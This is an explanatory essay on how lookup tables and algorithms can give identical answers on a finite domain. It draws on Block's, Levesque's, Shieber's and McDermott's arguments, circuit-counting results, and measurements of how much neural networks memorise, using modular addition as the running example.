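# Lookup tables and algorithms that give the same answers on a finite domain, and how internal structure can tell them apart

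## What do a lookup table and an algorithm have in common when they give the same answers?

A lookup table is a stored list of answers, one for each question that can come up. An algorithm, in the everyday sense, is a procedure for working out an answer. A printed multiplication table and long multiplication, for example, agree on every product the table covers. This overlap interests philosophers and computer scientists because it means someone could know all of a system's answers and still not know how it produces them. It also matters for artificial neural networks, whose inner workings come from training on examples, not from a programmer writing them line by line.

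### Functions, domains and sameness

In set theory a function is just a set of ordered pairs, each made up of an argument and its value, with no argument appearing twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) contrasts this with the idea of a function as a rule for getting from argument to value, and gives the example of "add 1" and "add 2, then subtract 1". These give the same set of pairs, so in set theory they are one function, but they look like different rules because the second has an extra step.

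A function's domain is the set of inputs it accepts, and a domain is finite if someone could in principle list all of it. Two procedures are extensionally equivalent on a domain when they give the same output for every input in it. Procedures that are equivalent on one domain may differ on a larger one. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses the philosopher Owen Flanagan's example of a computer that returns (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n for any number n. For the whole numbers from 1 to 5 the product is zero, so on that domain the computer is extensionally equivalent to a machine that copies its input. For input 6, however, the computer returns 126. Testing more inputs might reveal a difference like this, but on a finite domain there are eventually no more inputs to test.

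An intensional criterion is a test of how a system produces its outputs, not only of what they are. This is the logicians' sense of "intensional", and it is the useful one for comparing mechanisms, the internal causal processes that lead from input to output. Philosophers of language instead call two functions intensionally equivalent if they agree in every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "add 1" and "add 2, then subtract 1" are equivalent in that sense, since arithmetic presumably doesn't vary between worlds.

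### Modular addition as a rule and as a table

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. For a chosen number p, it adds two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeps the remainder after division by p. When p = 5, the rule is to add a and b, then subtract 5 if the total is 5 or more, so 3 and 4 give 2. The domain has 25 pairs, and the table below lists the answer to each.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
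|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A flat table is a mechanism that stores a separate entry for each input, with nothing shared between entries. Given 3 and 4, it returns the entry in row 3 and column 4, which is 2. Each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place, but the flat table makes no use of that pattern. It would work just as well with any of the 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) ways of filling the grid.

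A lookup table can compute any function with a finite domain, not only addition. The table stores each of the function's N inputs with its value. To find an answer, a program compares the given input with the stored ones until it finds a match, then returns the value stored with it. This takes at most N comparisons. Hardware designers also use lookup tables as components. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) describes one in which three input bits select one of eight stored bits. By changing those eight bits, a designer can get any of the 256 functions from three bits to one.

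A correct table can exist for a finite set of inputs even when no algorithm works for every input. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. But some finite table correctly records whether each program of fewer than a hundred characters stops, even if nobody can fill it in. So proving that a table exists doesn't show where its entries would come from. For modular addition, the obvious way to get them is to apply the rule.

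The size of the table grows with the square of p. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add modulo p, with p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. A computer can easily run all of them, so anyone can test a network on every possible input.

### What counts as an algorithm

There is no generally accepted formal definition of "algorithm". If any definite, finite procedure counts, then "go to row a, go to column b, read the entry" is also an algorithm, and the contrast with lookup tables disappears. A narrower working definition that preserves the contrast is a procedure whose parts each serve many inputs. In the rule for p = 5, the adding step serves all 25 pairs and the subtracting step serves the ten whose total is 5 or more. Choi (2026) draws the same distinction in *A Quantitative Definition of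 Intelligence*, where a table uses a unit of storage for each output, while an algorithm stores a rule once and reuses it.

This definition seems to imply that a flat table has a shared part, because its retrieval step serves every input. One reply is to read the definition as covering only the parts that determine which function is computed. The retrieval step isn't one of them, since it would be the same whichever of the 3 × 10¹⁷ functions the grid held. Only the entries make the answers sums, and no two inputs share an entry. This reading handles at least the clear cases.

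Algorithms can also contain tables. Choi describes school multiplication as a ten-by-ten table of digit products, about 700 bits, together with about 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying. Long multiplication reuses the entry for 7 × 8 whenever it multiplies a 7 by an 8. If the domain is only single digits, the table gives every answer without those rules, so whether a mechanism is a lookup table depends on the domain.

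Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, attempts a formal definition that distinguishes algorithms from both functions and programs. An algorithm is a finite graph whose arrows carry operations, and a program implements it if replacing each operation with a piece of code can produce that program. One program therefore implements many algorithms. For example, Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking remainders. A program that finds each remainder by repeated subtraction implements both "take remainders" and the more detailed "subtract repeatedly". A program that finds remainders in some other way implements only the less detailed algorithm. There can therefore be several correct answers about which algorithm a system contains, at different levels of detail.

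Seiller also concedes that one could present the complete list of a neural network's weights as an algorithm under this definition. But the list is as long as the thing it describes, and Seiller argues that it is not, in general, algorithmically informative. Seiller proposes succinctness as a remedy. A program of size n has a succinct algorithm if it implements one of size at most f(n), where f(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Most large programs have no succinct algorithm. Because the condition is defined for growing n, applying it to a single network of fixed size comes down to choosing a threshold.

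A similar difficulty affects Choi's test for whether a system "knows" a domain. The test requires the system's description to stay the same length as the number of independent outputs grows without limit. An electronic circuit that adds n-bit numbers fails, because longer numbers need more gates. A general program for addition passes, although the two agree on every n-bit input. The test therefore separates extensionally equivalent systems, but only by expanding the domain. A network with input slots for the numbers 0 to 112 cannot take 113 as an input, so any internal difference between it and a lookup table has to be present at that one size.

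### A table inside a neural network

A neural network multiplies numbers by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, use a simple kind for modular addition. The input has 2p slots, p for a and p for b. In this one-hot encoding, the slots for the actual values of a and b hold 1 and the rest hold 0. The hidden units sit between the input and the output. Each takes a weighted sum of the slots and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The output is p scores, one for each possible answer, and each score is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to favour the right answers. Many networks also add an adjustable constant to each sum. The weights and any such constants are the network's parameters.

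With such constants, one can build a flat table by hand, using one hidden unit for each pair. The unit for (3, 4) has a weight of 1 from the slot for a = 3, a weight of 1 from the slot for b = 4, zero weights from all other slots, and a constant of −1. When the input is (3, 4), the unit's value is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one of the two numbers matches, the sum is 0, and if neither does, the sum is −1, which the unit turns into 0. The unit is therefore active only for its own pair, and it connects with a weight of 1 to the score for the answer 2. The full table takes 25 such units for p = 5 and 12,769 for p = 113. Redirecting one unit's outgoing connection changes one answer and leaves the others as they were.

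The same trick works for any function of a fixed number of bits. For an input string with k ones, the hidden unit has a weight of 1 from every position where the string has a one, −1 from every position where it has a zero, and a constant of 1 − k. The unit's value is 1 for that string and 0 for every other. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, prove a version for numbers of fixed precision. Their network places a spike at each possible input and scales it to the value the function should have there. They add that the worst-behaved functions would need far more parameters than is feasible. In their main theorem, they instead take a circuit that computes something step by step and replace each gate with a small network. The resulting large network carries out the circuit's own steps. Both constructions use the same sort of unit, so knowing that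 a system is a neural network isn't enough to determine which kind of mechanism it contains.

In their main experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small network similar to those behind chatbots, on 30% of the pairs. Its input is the sequence "a b =", and it represents each symbol with an embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then move information about both a and b to the position of the equals sign. A layer of 512 hidden units processes the result, and a final set of weights turns it into 113 output scores, called logits. Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by composing rotations around a circle. The network has too few hidden units to give each pair its own, but whether that rules out a stored table depends on how densely weights can store answers.

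### Why checking every input does not decide

Suppose someone tests a system on all 12,769 pairs and every answer is correct. The resulting list of inputs and outputs is the function itself. A flat table and the rule would both produce exactly this list, so the test can't show which one the system uses. Testing more inputs might ordinarily settle the question, but this test already covered the whole domain.

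Buller calls procedures with the same inputs and outputs weakly equivalent, and observes that if one algorithm computes a function, then indefinitely many do. Because they all behave the same way, evidence for one over another has to come from the states between input and output. Strong equivalence also requires each intermediate state of one procedure to correspond to exactly one state of the other, with matching transitions. This is too strict for telling tables from algorithms, because "add 1" and "add 2, then subtract 1" are not strongly equivalent, yet neither is a table. A useful criterion has to count some differences in intermediate states and not others, and much of the disagreement is about which differences should count.

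A network's answers can stay the same during training while its internal structure changes. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks on part of the pairs for p = 31. Over a stretch of training chosen in advance, every network answered all its training pairs correctly. Over the same stretch, accuracy on the withheld pairs rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of the variation in the hidden units that depended only on the sum a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Each network at the start of the stretch was therefore extensionally equivalent, on its training pairs, to the same network at the end.

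An algorithm cannot be defined as whatever succeeds on inputs withheld from training, because a table written in by hand would also succeed. Such success is still good evidence about training, since a network cannot simply have stored answers it never received. Networks can also learn an orderly mechanism when no inputs are withheld. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks on all 529 pairs for p = 23 and found a mechanism built from periodic waves. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) found the same kind of mechanism in another network trained on every pair.

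A lookup table can give the same answers as an algorithm well beyond toy arithmetic. A machine that accepts inputs of limited length in a fixed alphabet has finitely many possible inputs. Kratsios and colleagues put the number at no more than 4^(d(q+1)) for a list of d numbers stored at precision q. A machine with bounded memory may receive an endless stream of symbols, but its behaviour at each step depends only on its current memory state and the current symbol. There are finitely many combinations of those, so a table could list what the machine does for each one. The tables soon become absurdly large. Choi counts 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 words over a vocabulary of 10,000, against roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever build that flat table. This objection concerns the table's size rather than the correctness of its answers, and it does not apply to a table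 of 12,769 entries.

### The difference, and the evidence for it

The question of how a table differs from an algorithm is easy to confuse with the question of how an investigator could tell which one a system contains.

In a 1966 experiment that Buller recounts, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds, waited two seconds, then showed a single digit and asked whether it had been on the list. A person could search memory and stop at the first match, or go through the whole list before answering. Both searches give the same answer, but only the second continues after a match. Reaction times rose with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position in it, which suggests that people search to the end. Reaction time is only indirect evidence of how someone searches, because a programmer could produce the same pattern by adding a delay to the search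 that stops early. Buller is more sceptical still, and argues that this type of evidence can favour one theory over another only if kinds of computational state correspond to kinds of brain state.

Investigators of a neural network are better placed because they can read every weight and hidden value. But Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, note that a complete mathematical description of a network would be useless on its own for explaining what the network does. They also warn against relying on probes, which are separate classifiers that predict some property from a network's hidden values, because a probe may recover information that the network never uses. In the hand-built table, for instance, the hidden units identify the input pair, so a sufficiently flexible probe could recover the unreduced total a + b from them, even though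 the network doesn't use that total to answer.

For this reason, much of the evidence comes from interventions, in which an experimenter changes an internal state and observes which outputs change. Millière and Buckner take the idea of causation behind this method from the philosopher James Woodward, for whom X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables a component. Activation patching is more delicate. The experimenter runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one component's values with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component was carrying information that the model uses.

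On the p = 5 task, ablating the hidden unit for (3, 4) in the hand-built table makes one answer wrong, while disabling the subtracting step in the rule makes the answers wrong for all ten pairs that total 5 or more. Widespread damage is evidence of a rule, but it can mislead. Cutting off the table network's output score for 2 makes five answers wrong, because five pairs have that answer, even though their entries are still separate. Interpreting an intervention therefore requires a criterion for which kind of sharing matters.

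Researchers have proposed several ways to tell an algorithm from a lookup table by its internal structure. One is to compare the size of the mechanism with the size of the table it would replace. Another is to check whether different inputs lead to the same intermediate result, a value the mechanism computes on the way to the answer, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 might both lead to 5. A third is to check whether the mechanism uses one subroutine in several places, as column addition uses the same carrying step in every column. A fourth is to check whether it uses the problem's symmetries, which are changes to the input that leave the answer alone or alter it in a regular way. In modular addition, for example, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 doesn't change the answer. Finally, one can look for the shortest explanation that accounts for every answer and measure how much shorter it is than one that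 goes through the inputs one at a time.

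## Why does it matter how a correct answer is produced?

The best-known argument that answers alone are not enough concerns conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 1956 the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy objected that a machine could in principle succeed by looking up every response in a "dictionary" with an entry for each possible input and conversation history. They thought few people would call that thinking. The philosopher Ned Block developed the objection into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

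### A machine that looks up its side of the conversation

Block first defines intelligence purely in terms of behaviour, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Block then describes a machine that fits the definition.

People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A very large team of programmers could list all those that read as conversations in which the second speaker always makes sense, perhaps giving that speaker the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give, and store the list on tape. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth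 sentence of one of them. A second version arranges the conversations as a tree, with a single stored reply to each remark, so it doesn't store the same opening many times.

Block's machine can respond sensibly to anything, so it meets the behavioural definition of intelligence. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and concludes that the definition is wrong and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Block calls this view psychologism. It is fairly modest, since Block would still count Martians as intelligent if they talked and acted as people do but had quite different psychological mechanisms. The argument excludes one kind of process and doesn't say which process is required.

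Block considers the machine unintelligent because of how it works, regardless of how it came to exist. He says that it echoes its programmers' intelligence, but adds that an identical machine formed by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

Block's verdict still rests on intuition, and he admits he has no worked-out account of the "richness" that the machine lacks. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005) that the reason to deny the machine intelligence is its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. To compare tables with algorithms, it is enough to accept the weaker premise that Aunt Bertha and the machine could give the same replies but arrive at them differently, and this premise requires no theory of intelligence.

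### A table too large to build

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque made this objection with a much simpler task. Someone who cannot add sits in a "summation room", receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their total. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and after the twentieth copies out the total printed there. The book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even with Levesque's generous estimate of 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰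 entries. A book shortened to 10²⁰ entries would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the total for a random list.

Book B gives the same totals but is only pamphlet-length. It has a ten-by-ten table of digit sums and four short procedures for working through the columns, much as children learn to do. Levesque argues that a person who memorised Book B would really be adding, even if they had never heard the word, while a person using Book A would only be looking up totals.

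*Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber 2006) uses the size limit to learn about a system from its answers. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so the length it can cover grows only logarithmically with storage. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold 10¹²⁰ bits, rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰, and assumes that English carries about one bit per character. That would cover only about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) calculates a limit of 37 seconds for a memory the size of the visible universe, or 27 seconds after allowing for the time signals take to cross it. Making the universe ten times wider adds only 0.6 seconds. So if a system responds sensibly in a random sample of longer conversations, it is almost certainly not using a complete table.

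Block answers the charge of impossibility by saying that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition was a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in a 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, replies that Turing never offered a definition and needed the test to work only in the actual world. This is a fair defence of Turing but not of the definition. Shieber accepts Block's argument in principle and adds a limit on storage, but that doesn't save the definition either. Block had already considered a similar amendment and pointed out that it gives up the original claim, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine.

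The size argument therefore shows that nobody can build these particular tables, but not that using one would be the same process as adding or conversing. Levesque agrees that if Book A existed, someone could use it to produce correct totals without knowing how to add. The argument depends on this difference, because if looking up a total were already a way of adding, it wouldn't matter whether Book A could exist.

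Ruling out the table also leaves open what the system does instead. Levesque claims that the only alternative is to break the numbers into parts and combine partial results, and that any such procedure counts as addition if it extends easily to other lists. Levesque doesn't prove this, and though it is plausible for sums, it is much less clear for conversation. Block imagines a computer that predicts someone's replies by calculating the motion of every particle in their body. It wouldn't need an enormous table, but it isn't obvious that it would be thinking the person's thoughts.

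### Turning a program into a table

The computer scientist Drew McDermott makes a different objection in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He estimates that the table would have more than 10¹⁷,⁰⁰⁰ entries but is willing to imagine that it exists. The question is then why it should be less intelligent than a program that gives the same replies.

Suppose there is a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she would. It reads a remark, works out a reply from its store of knowledge, updates the store and waits for the next remark. McDermott rewrites this program in steps that never change its output:

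1. Replace the instruction to read a remark and react to it with a separate branch for each possible remark.
2. Within each branch the remark is now known, so work out the reply in advance and leave only an instruction to print it. Settle any random choices in advance too.
3. Do the same for the second remark, the third and so on, until every branch has used up the hour.

The result is a list of instructions of the form "if the remarks so far were these, print this", which amounts to Block's table. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, routinely make small changes of this sort to speed programs up. McDermott sees no step at which intelligence could vanish, and concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table. He assumes that a computational model of a mind is possible, at least leaving conscious experience aside.

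The same rewriting works on the rule for addition modulo 5. Branching on a gives five smaller programs. The one for a = 3 adds 3 to b and subtracts 5 if the sum is 5 or more. Its subtraction step is used for three inputs, while the step in the original program was used for ten. Branching on b as well leaves 25 instructions such as "if a = 3 and b = 4, print 2". This program does no adding when it runs, because all the adding was done during the rewriting.

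So the program's way of working is lost as it becomes a table, even if the change is gradual and any exact dividing line would be arbitrary. This is true even though McDermott may be right that the table keeps the program's mental states. In McDermott's own proof, the program at first stores the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, in one place. By the end, that store of knowledge is gone, and the reply "Herb" occurs in a huge number of branches.

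McDermott also warns against inferring too much from a diagram. Any computer that runs for a limited time passes through finitely many states, so someone could draw its possible histories as a tree, like the tree version of Block's machine. The tree would show which state follows which, but not whether the computer finds the next state by reading a stored entry or by calculating it.

### Damage, correction and change

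A table and an algorithm that give the same answer on every input may give different answers once someone alters them. This is the main practical reason to care which one a system contains.

Suppose each of Levesque's books has one misprint. In Book A, it makes the answer wrong for one list out of 10²⁰⁰. In Book B, the digit table gives 7 + 8 as 14. The procedure adds a digit to a running total 200 times per list, and roughly one in a hundred of those steps uses the faulty entry, so more than four-fifths of random lists come out wrong. Correcting that entry fixes them all. In Book A, each correction fixes one list, which is useful for changing a single answer without affecting the rest, but impractical if there are many mistakes.

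How a system produces its answers affects how much we can learn from a partial test. A dozen random lists would almost certainly use every entry in Book B's digit table, so someone who knew that a system worked from Book B could learn a lot from a dozen correct totals. With Book A, the same totals would confirm only twelve entries.

If Aunt Bertha remarried, a programmer could correct her husband's name once in the original program's store of knowledge, but in the table would have to find and change every branch where the name affects a reply. Block accepts that the conversation machine would need periodic reprogramming to keep up with the news, though a machine that knew nothing of recent events could still pass for an intelligent castaway.

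A small change to a task can alter every answer. Suppose the task changes from a + b modulo 5 to a + b + 1 modulo 5. The rule needs one more step, while all 25 entries in the flat table become wrong. An engineer could keep the entries and add 1 modulo 5 after each lookup, but the mechanism would no longer be a flat table, because the new step helps determine every answer.

Enlarging the domain has a similar effect. To go from addition modulo 5 to addition modulo 7, a programmer replaces 5 with 7 in the rule. The table needs 24 new entries and corrections to ten old ones. Levesque thinks one extra page might be enough for Book B to cover lists and numbers of any length, but adding one more number to the list would make Book A ten billion times larger. The parable *Artificial Addition* describes people who extend their adding machines one range of numbers at a time, hoping that real addition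 will appear once the machines have stored enough arithmetical facts.

An algorithm inside a network doesn't extend to larger inputs by itself, because the network's input slots are fixed, but an engineer could reuse most of the mechanism in a larger network. Block makes a related point about the objection that people with unlimited memory could converse indefinitely, while the table would eventually run out. Block agrees, but notes that saying which parts get the extra memory and which stay the same requires describing the mechanism, so the objection already goes beyond behaviour.

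### When the table is small

When the table is small enough to build, the argument from size no longer applies, but all these differences remain, as Levesque accepts. The sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would fill 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considered about the limit of what engineers could store in 2009. Someone who answered by retrieving one of those entries would not be adding. But Levesque also describes a Book C, which adds twenty numbers by using the same stored sums to look up a new running total at each step. Levesque counts this as real addition with unusually large "digits". The stored table is the same size in both cases, but only Book C's procedure combines several lookups to reach an answer.

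A speaker could easily memorise the meaning of every sentence in the philosopher Gareth Evans's imaginary language of a hundred sentences. A lookup table for modular addition with p = 113 would also be small, since its 12,769 answers take seven bits each, or about 11 kilobytes in total. No law of physics prevents a system from storing that much, and a domain this small doesn't allow the longer tests in Shieber's argument. Size could still rule out a lookup table if the system itself had too little room for the answers.

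## Does the number of parameters show whether a network holds a table?

Showing that a network is too small to hold a table requires comparing the space an arbitrary table needs with the network's storage capacity. The space needed is easy to calculate, but the capacity depends on how the network stores information, and estimates of it differ widely.

### Most functions have no short cut

A function from n bits to one bit has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the answer to each can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, can compute all of them. Claude Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) worked out how large the circuits have to be.

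The proof is a counting argument, and the University of Washington lecture notes *Tight Bounds for Circuits and Counting Arguments* give a short version. A description of a circuit with s gates lists each gate's kind and the sources of its two inputs. With three kinds of gate and at most s sources for each input, there are 3s² possibilities per gate, plus n more for reading one of the input bits directly. That makes at most (3s² + n)^s circuits, which is less than 2^(3s log₂ s) for all but the smallest circuits. If s is 2ⁿ/(3n), the total is below 2^(2ⁿ), the number of Boolean functions of n bits, so some functions have no circuit that small.

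Almost none do. Circuits with 2ⁿ/(4n) gates can compute at most one function in 2^(2ⁿ⁻²). Two numbers below 128 take 14 bits to write down, so n = 14 and at most one function in 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ has a circuit of 292 gates or fewer. In other lecture notes, Beame and Sabharwal (2004) state the sharper form of Shannon's result, that most functions need about 2ⁿ/n gates. They also give a result Lupanov published in 1965, that about 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for every function, so a typical function needs about as many gates as the worst one.

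Most functions have no mechanism much smaller than their table when both are measured in bits. Lupanov's circuits have about 2ⁿ/n gates, compared with 2ⁿ entries in the table, but specifying a gate and its connections takes roughly n bits, while a table entry is a single bit. The circuit and the table therefore take about the same number of bits.

Lupanov's circuits also show a problem with the working definition of an algorithm as a procedure whose parts each serve many inputs. For large n, the circuits have far fewer gates than there are inputs, so inputs have to share gates even if the answers were chosen by coin toss. This sharing comes from efficient packing, not from any pattern in the task. The definition needs a further condition, such as that the sharing saves much more than it would for an arbitrary function.

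Modular addition easily meets that condition. For p = 113, by a rough count, a circuit needs 58 gates to add two seven-bit numbers column by column, about 40 more to subtract 113, and about 20 to choose between the two results. These roughly 120 gates compute all seven bits of the answer, whereas nearly every function with a one-bit answer needs more than 292.

### What follows from a small mechanism

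A mechanism that answers every input correctly but is too small to hold an arbitrary table for the domain can't be storing each answer independently. It must be using some regularity in the answers that allows a smaller mechanism to produce them. Shieber made the same kind of argument about Block's conversation machine, whose table would be too large to fit in the universe.

This inference is valid, but it doesn't identify the regularity. Since a + b = b + a, a table for p = 113 could keep only 6,441 of the 12,769 entries. A mechanism that puts the larger number first and looks up the answer would be too small to hold the full table, though most of it would still be a table. Another mechanism could add a and b and look up the remainder in a list of the 225 possible totals. The regularity may also be invisible in the answers. A fairly small circuit can produce a good cipher's output, which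 looks random to anyone without the key.

A large number of parameters does not show that a network holds a table. An engineer can add idle parameters to any network, so a large one may contain a very short rule.

### Bits rather than parameters

Applying this to a neural network requires its size in bits, which *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) estimates by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of bits in each. A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(Pb) settings, so it can compute at most that many functions.

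For modular addition with p = 113, specifying one of 113 possible answers takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits. The full table has 113² = 12,769 entries, so it takes about 87,000 bits. A network with 32-bit parameters therefore needs at least 2,722 of them to be able to store any possible table of this size.

A network can be much smaller than that and still add correctly. Three hidden units are enough if each replaces negative sums with zero (a ReLU). The first computes a + b, the second a + b − 112, and the third a + b − 113. The second minus the third is 0 when the total is below 113 and 1 otherwise, so subtracting 113 times that difference from the first gives the remainder, r. Each possible answer c then gets the score 2cr − c², which is highest when c = r. With one-hot inputs and 113 output scores, this network has 1,133 parameters, or about 36,000 bits at 32 bits each. It is right on all 12,769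 pairs, but it has too few bits to hold an arbitrary table.

A network with far fewer parameters than examples can still be little more than a table of those examples. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes ReLU networks that memorise N examples with two possible labels using only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. By Shannon's kind of counting, N arbitrary labels contain N bits, so √N parameters have to carry about √N bits each. These networks pack many labels into the digits of each weight and unpack them over many layers. The paper also proves that, for almost any source of data, some memorising network of this size does badly on new examples.

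### How much trained networks store

The number of bits in a network's file is a poor guide to how much information training stores there, because nobody trains networks to use every digit of every weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the stored information by training small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Because the sequences had no regularities, a model could predict one only by having stored it.

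The models had one to eight layers and about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and each trained for a million steps. Morris and colleagues then calculated how many bits it would take to write out the dataset using a model's predictions. They subtracted this from the dataset's full size, at 704 bits per sequence, to get the amount the model had stored. With larger datasets the stored amount rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity.

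Morris and colleagues measured an average storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, with individual models ranging from 2.9 to 4.2. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits stored nothing. They note that these figures are lower bounds, since training may miss better settings of the weights.

Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on made-up facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained networks closer to the ones in this debate, two-layer transformers with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. The training data were between 1,000 and 9,300 random examples, using the same vocabulary as for arithmetic with p = 113. Capacity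 grew by 0.785 bits per additional parameter, less than a quarter of the figure from Morris and colleagues.

Part of the gap probably comes from the training method. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network at each training step. Both make memorising harder. If they explain part of the gap, the number of bits stored per parameter depends on both the network and its training method, so there is no single rate for converting parameters to stored answers.

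### The one-layer transformer for p = 113

The same calculation works for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) lists the same dimensions for a transformer trained on addition. The embeddings of 113 numbers and the equals sign take 114 × 128 = 14,592 parameters, and the markers for the three positions take 384. The attention heads have 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536, the weights into and out of the 512 hidden units come to 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072, and the output scores need 128 × 113 = 14,464. The total is 226,048, plus a few hundred constants.

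| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Room in the transformer (bits) | Parameters that would hold the 87,000-bit table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 177,000 | 111,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 452,000 | 44,000 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 814,000 | 24,000 |
| Every digit of a 32-bit number | 32 | 7,200,000 | 2,700 |

The transformer has room for the complete table twice over on the lowest estimate, and more than nine times over on the figure from Morris and colleagues, so we cannot rule out a table from its size. The 30% of pairs it saw in training would take up even less room, about 26,000 bits.

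The transformer has 512 hidden units, too few for each pair to have its own, but the capacity experiments show that networks can store unrelated answers in the same weights. If a transformer of this size memorised the answers, each hidden unit would contribute to many of them, as the gates do in Lupanov's circuits.

Song and Ye came closer to the boundary with modular division, which has 12,656 pairs for p = 113. They trained networks on half of the pairs, whose answers contain about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise that half and about 110,000 to memorise the whole table. The smallest networks that were nearly perfect on both halves had slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters.

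Whether these networks were too small to hold the table depends on how many bits each parameter can store. At 0.785 bits per parameter they had room for only half the table, but at 3.6 they had room for two copies. The lower rate is the better guide to what this training method would have stored, since Song and Ye measured it with the same kind of network and the same settings. It doesn't rule out that other weights could have held the whole table. The stronger evidence against storage is that the training data left out half of the answers.

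A network can have enough parameters to memorise its training data and still learn to divide without memorising first. Song and Ye saw this over a range of sizes above the estimated 55,000 parameters needed to memorise it. Memorising was possible at these sizes but slow. According to the fitted curve, a network takes about 3,100 passes through the data to memorise a random dataset that fills half its capacity, and about 37 for one that fills a tenth. Song and Ye consistently saw memorisation first and correct answers on new pairs later, the delay known as grokking, only in networks large enough to memorise quickly. Most of these large networks still ended up dividing correctly.

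### Different building blocks give different counts

The number of parts needed to compute a function also depends on what each part can do. In Boolean circuits, the choice of gates matters little for most functions. Further University of Washington notes show that Shannon's bound for these functions holds for any choice of gates with one or two inputs. But the choice of units can matter a great deal for a particular function computed by a neural network.

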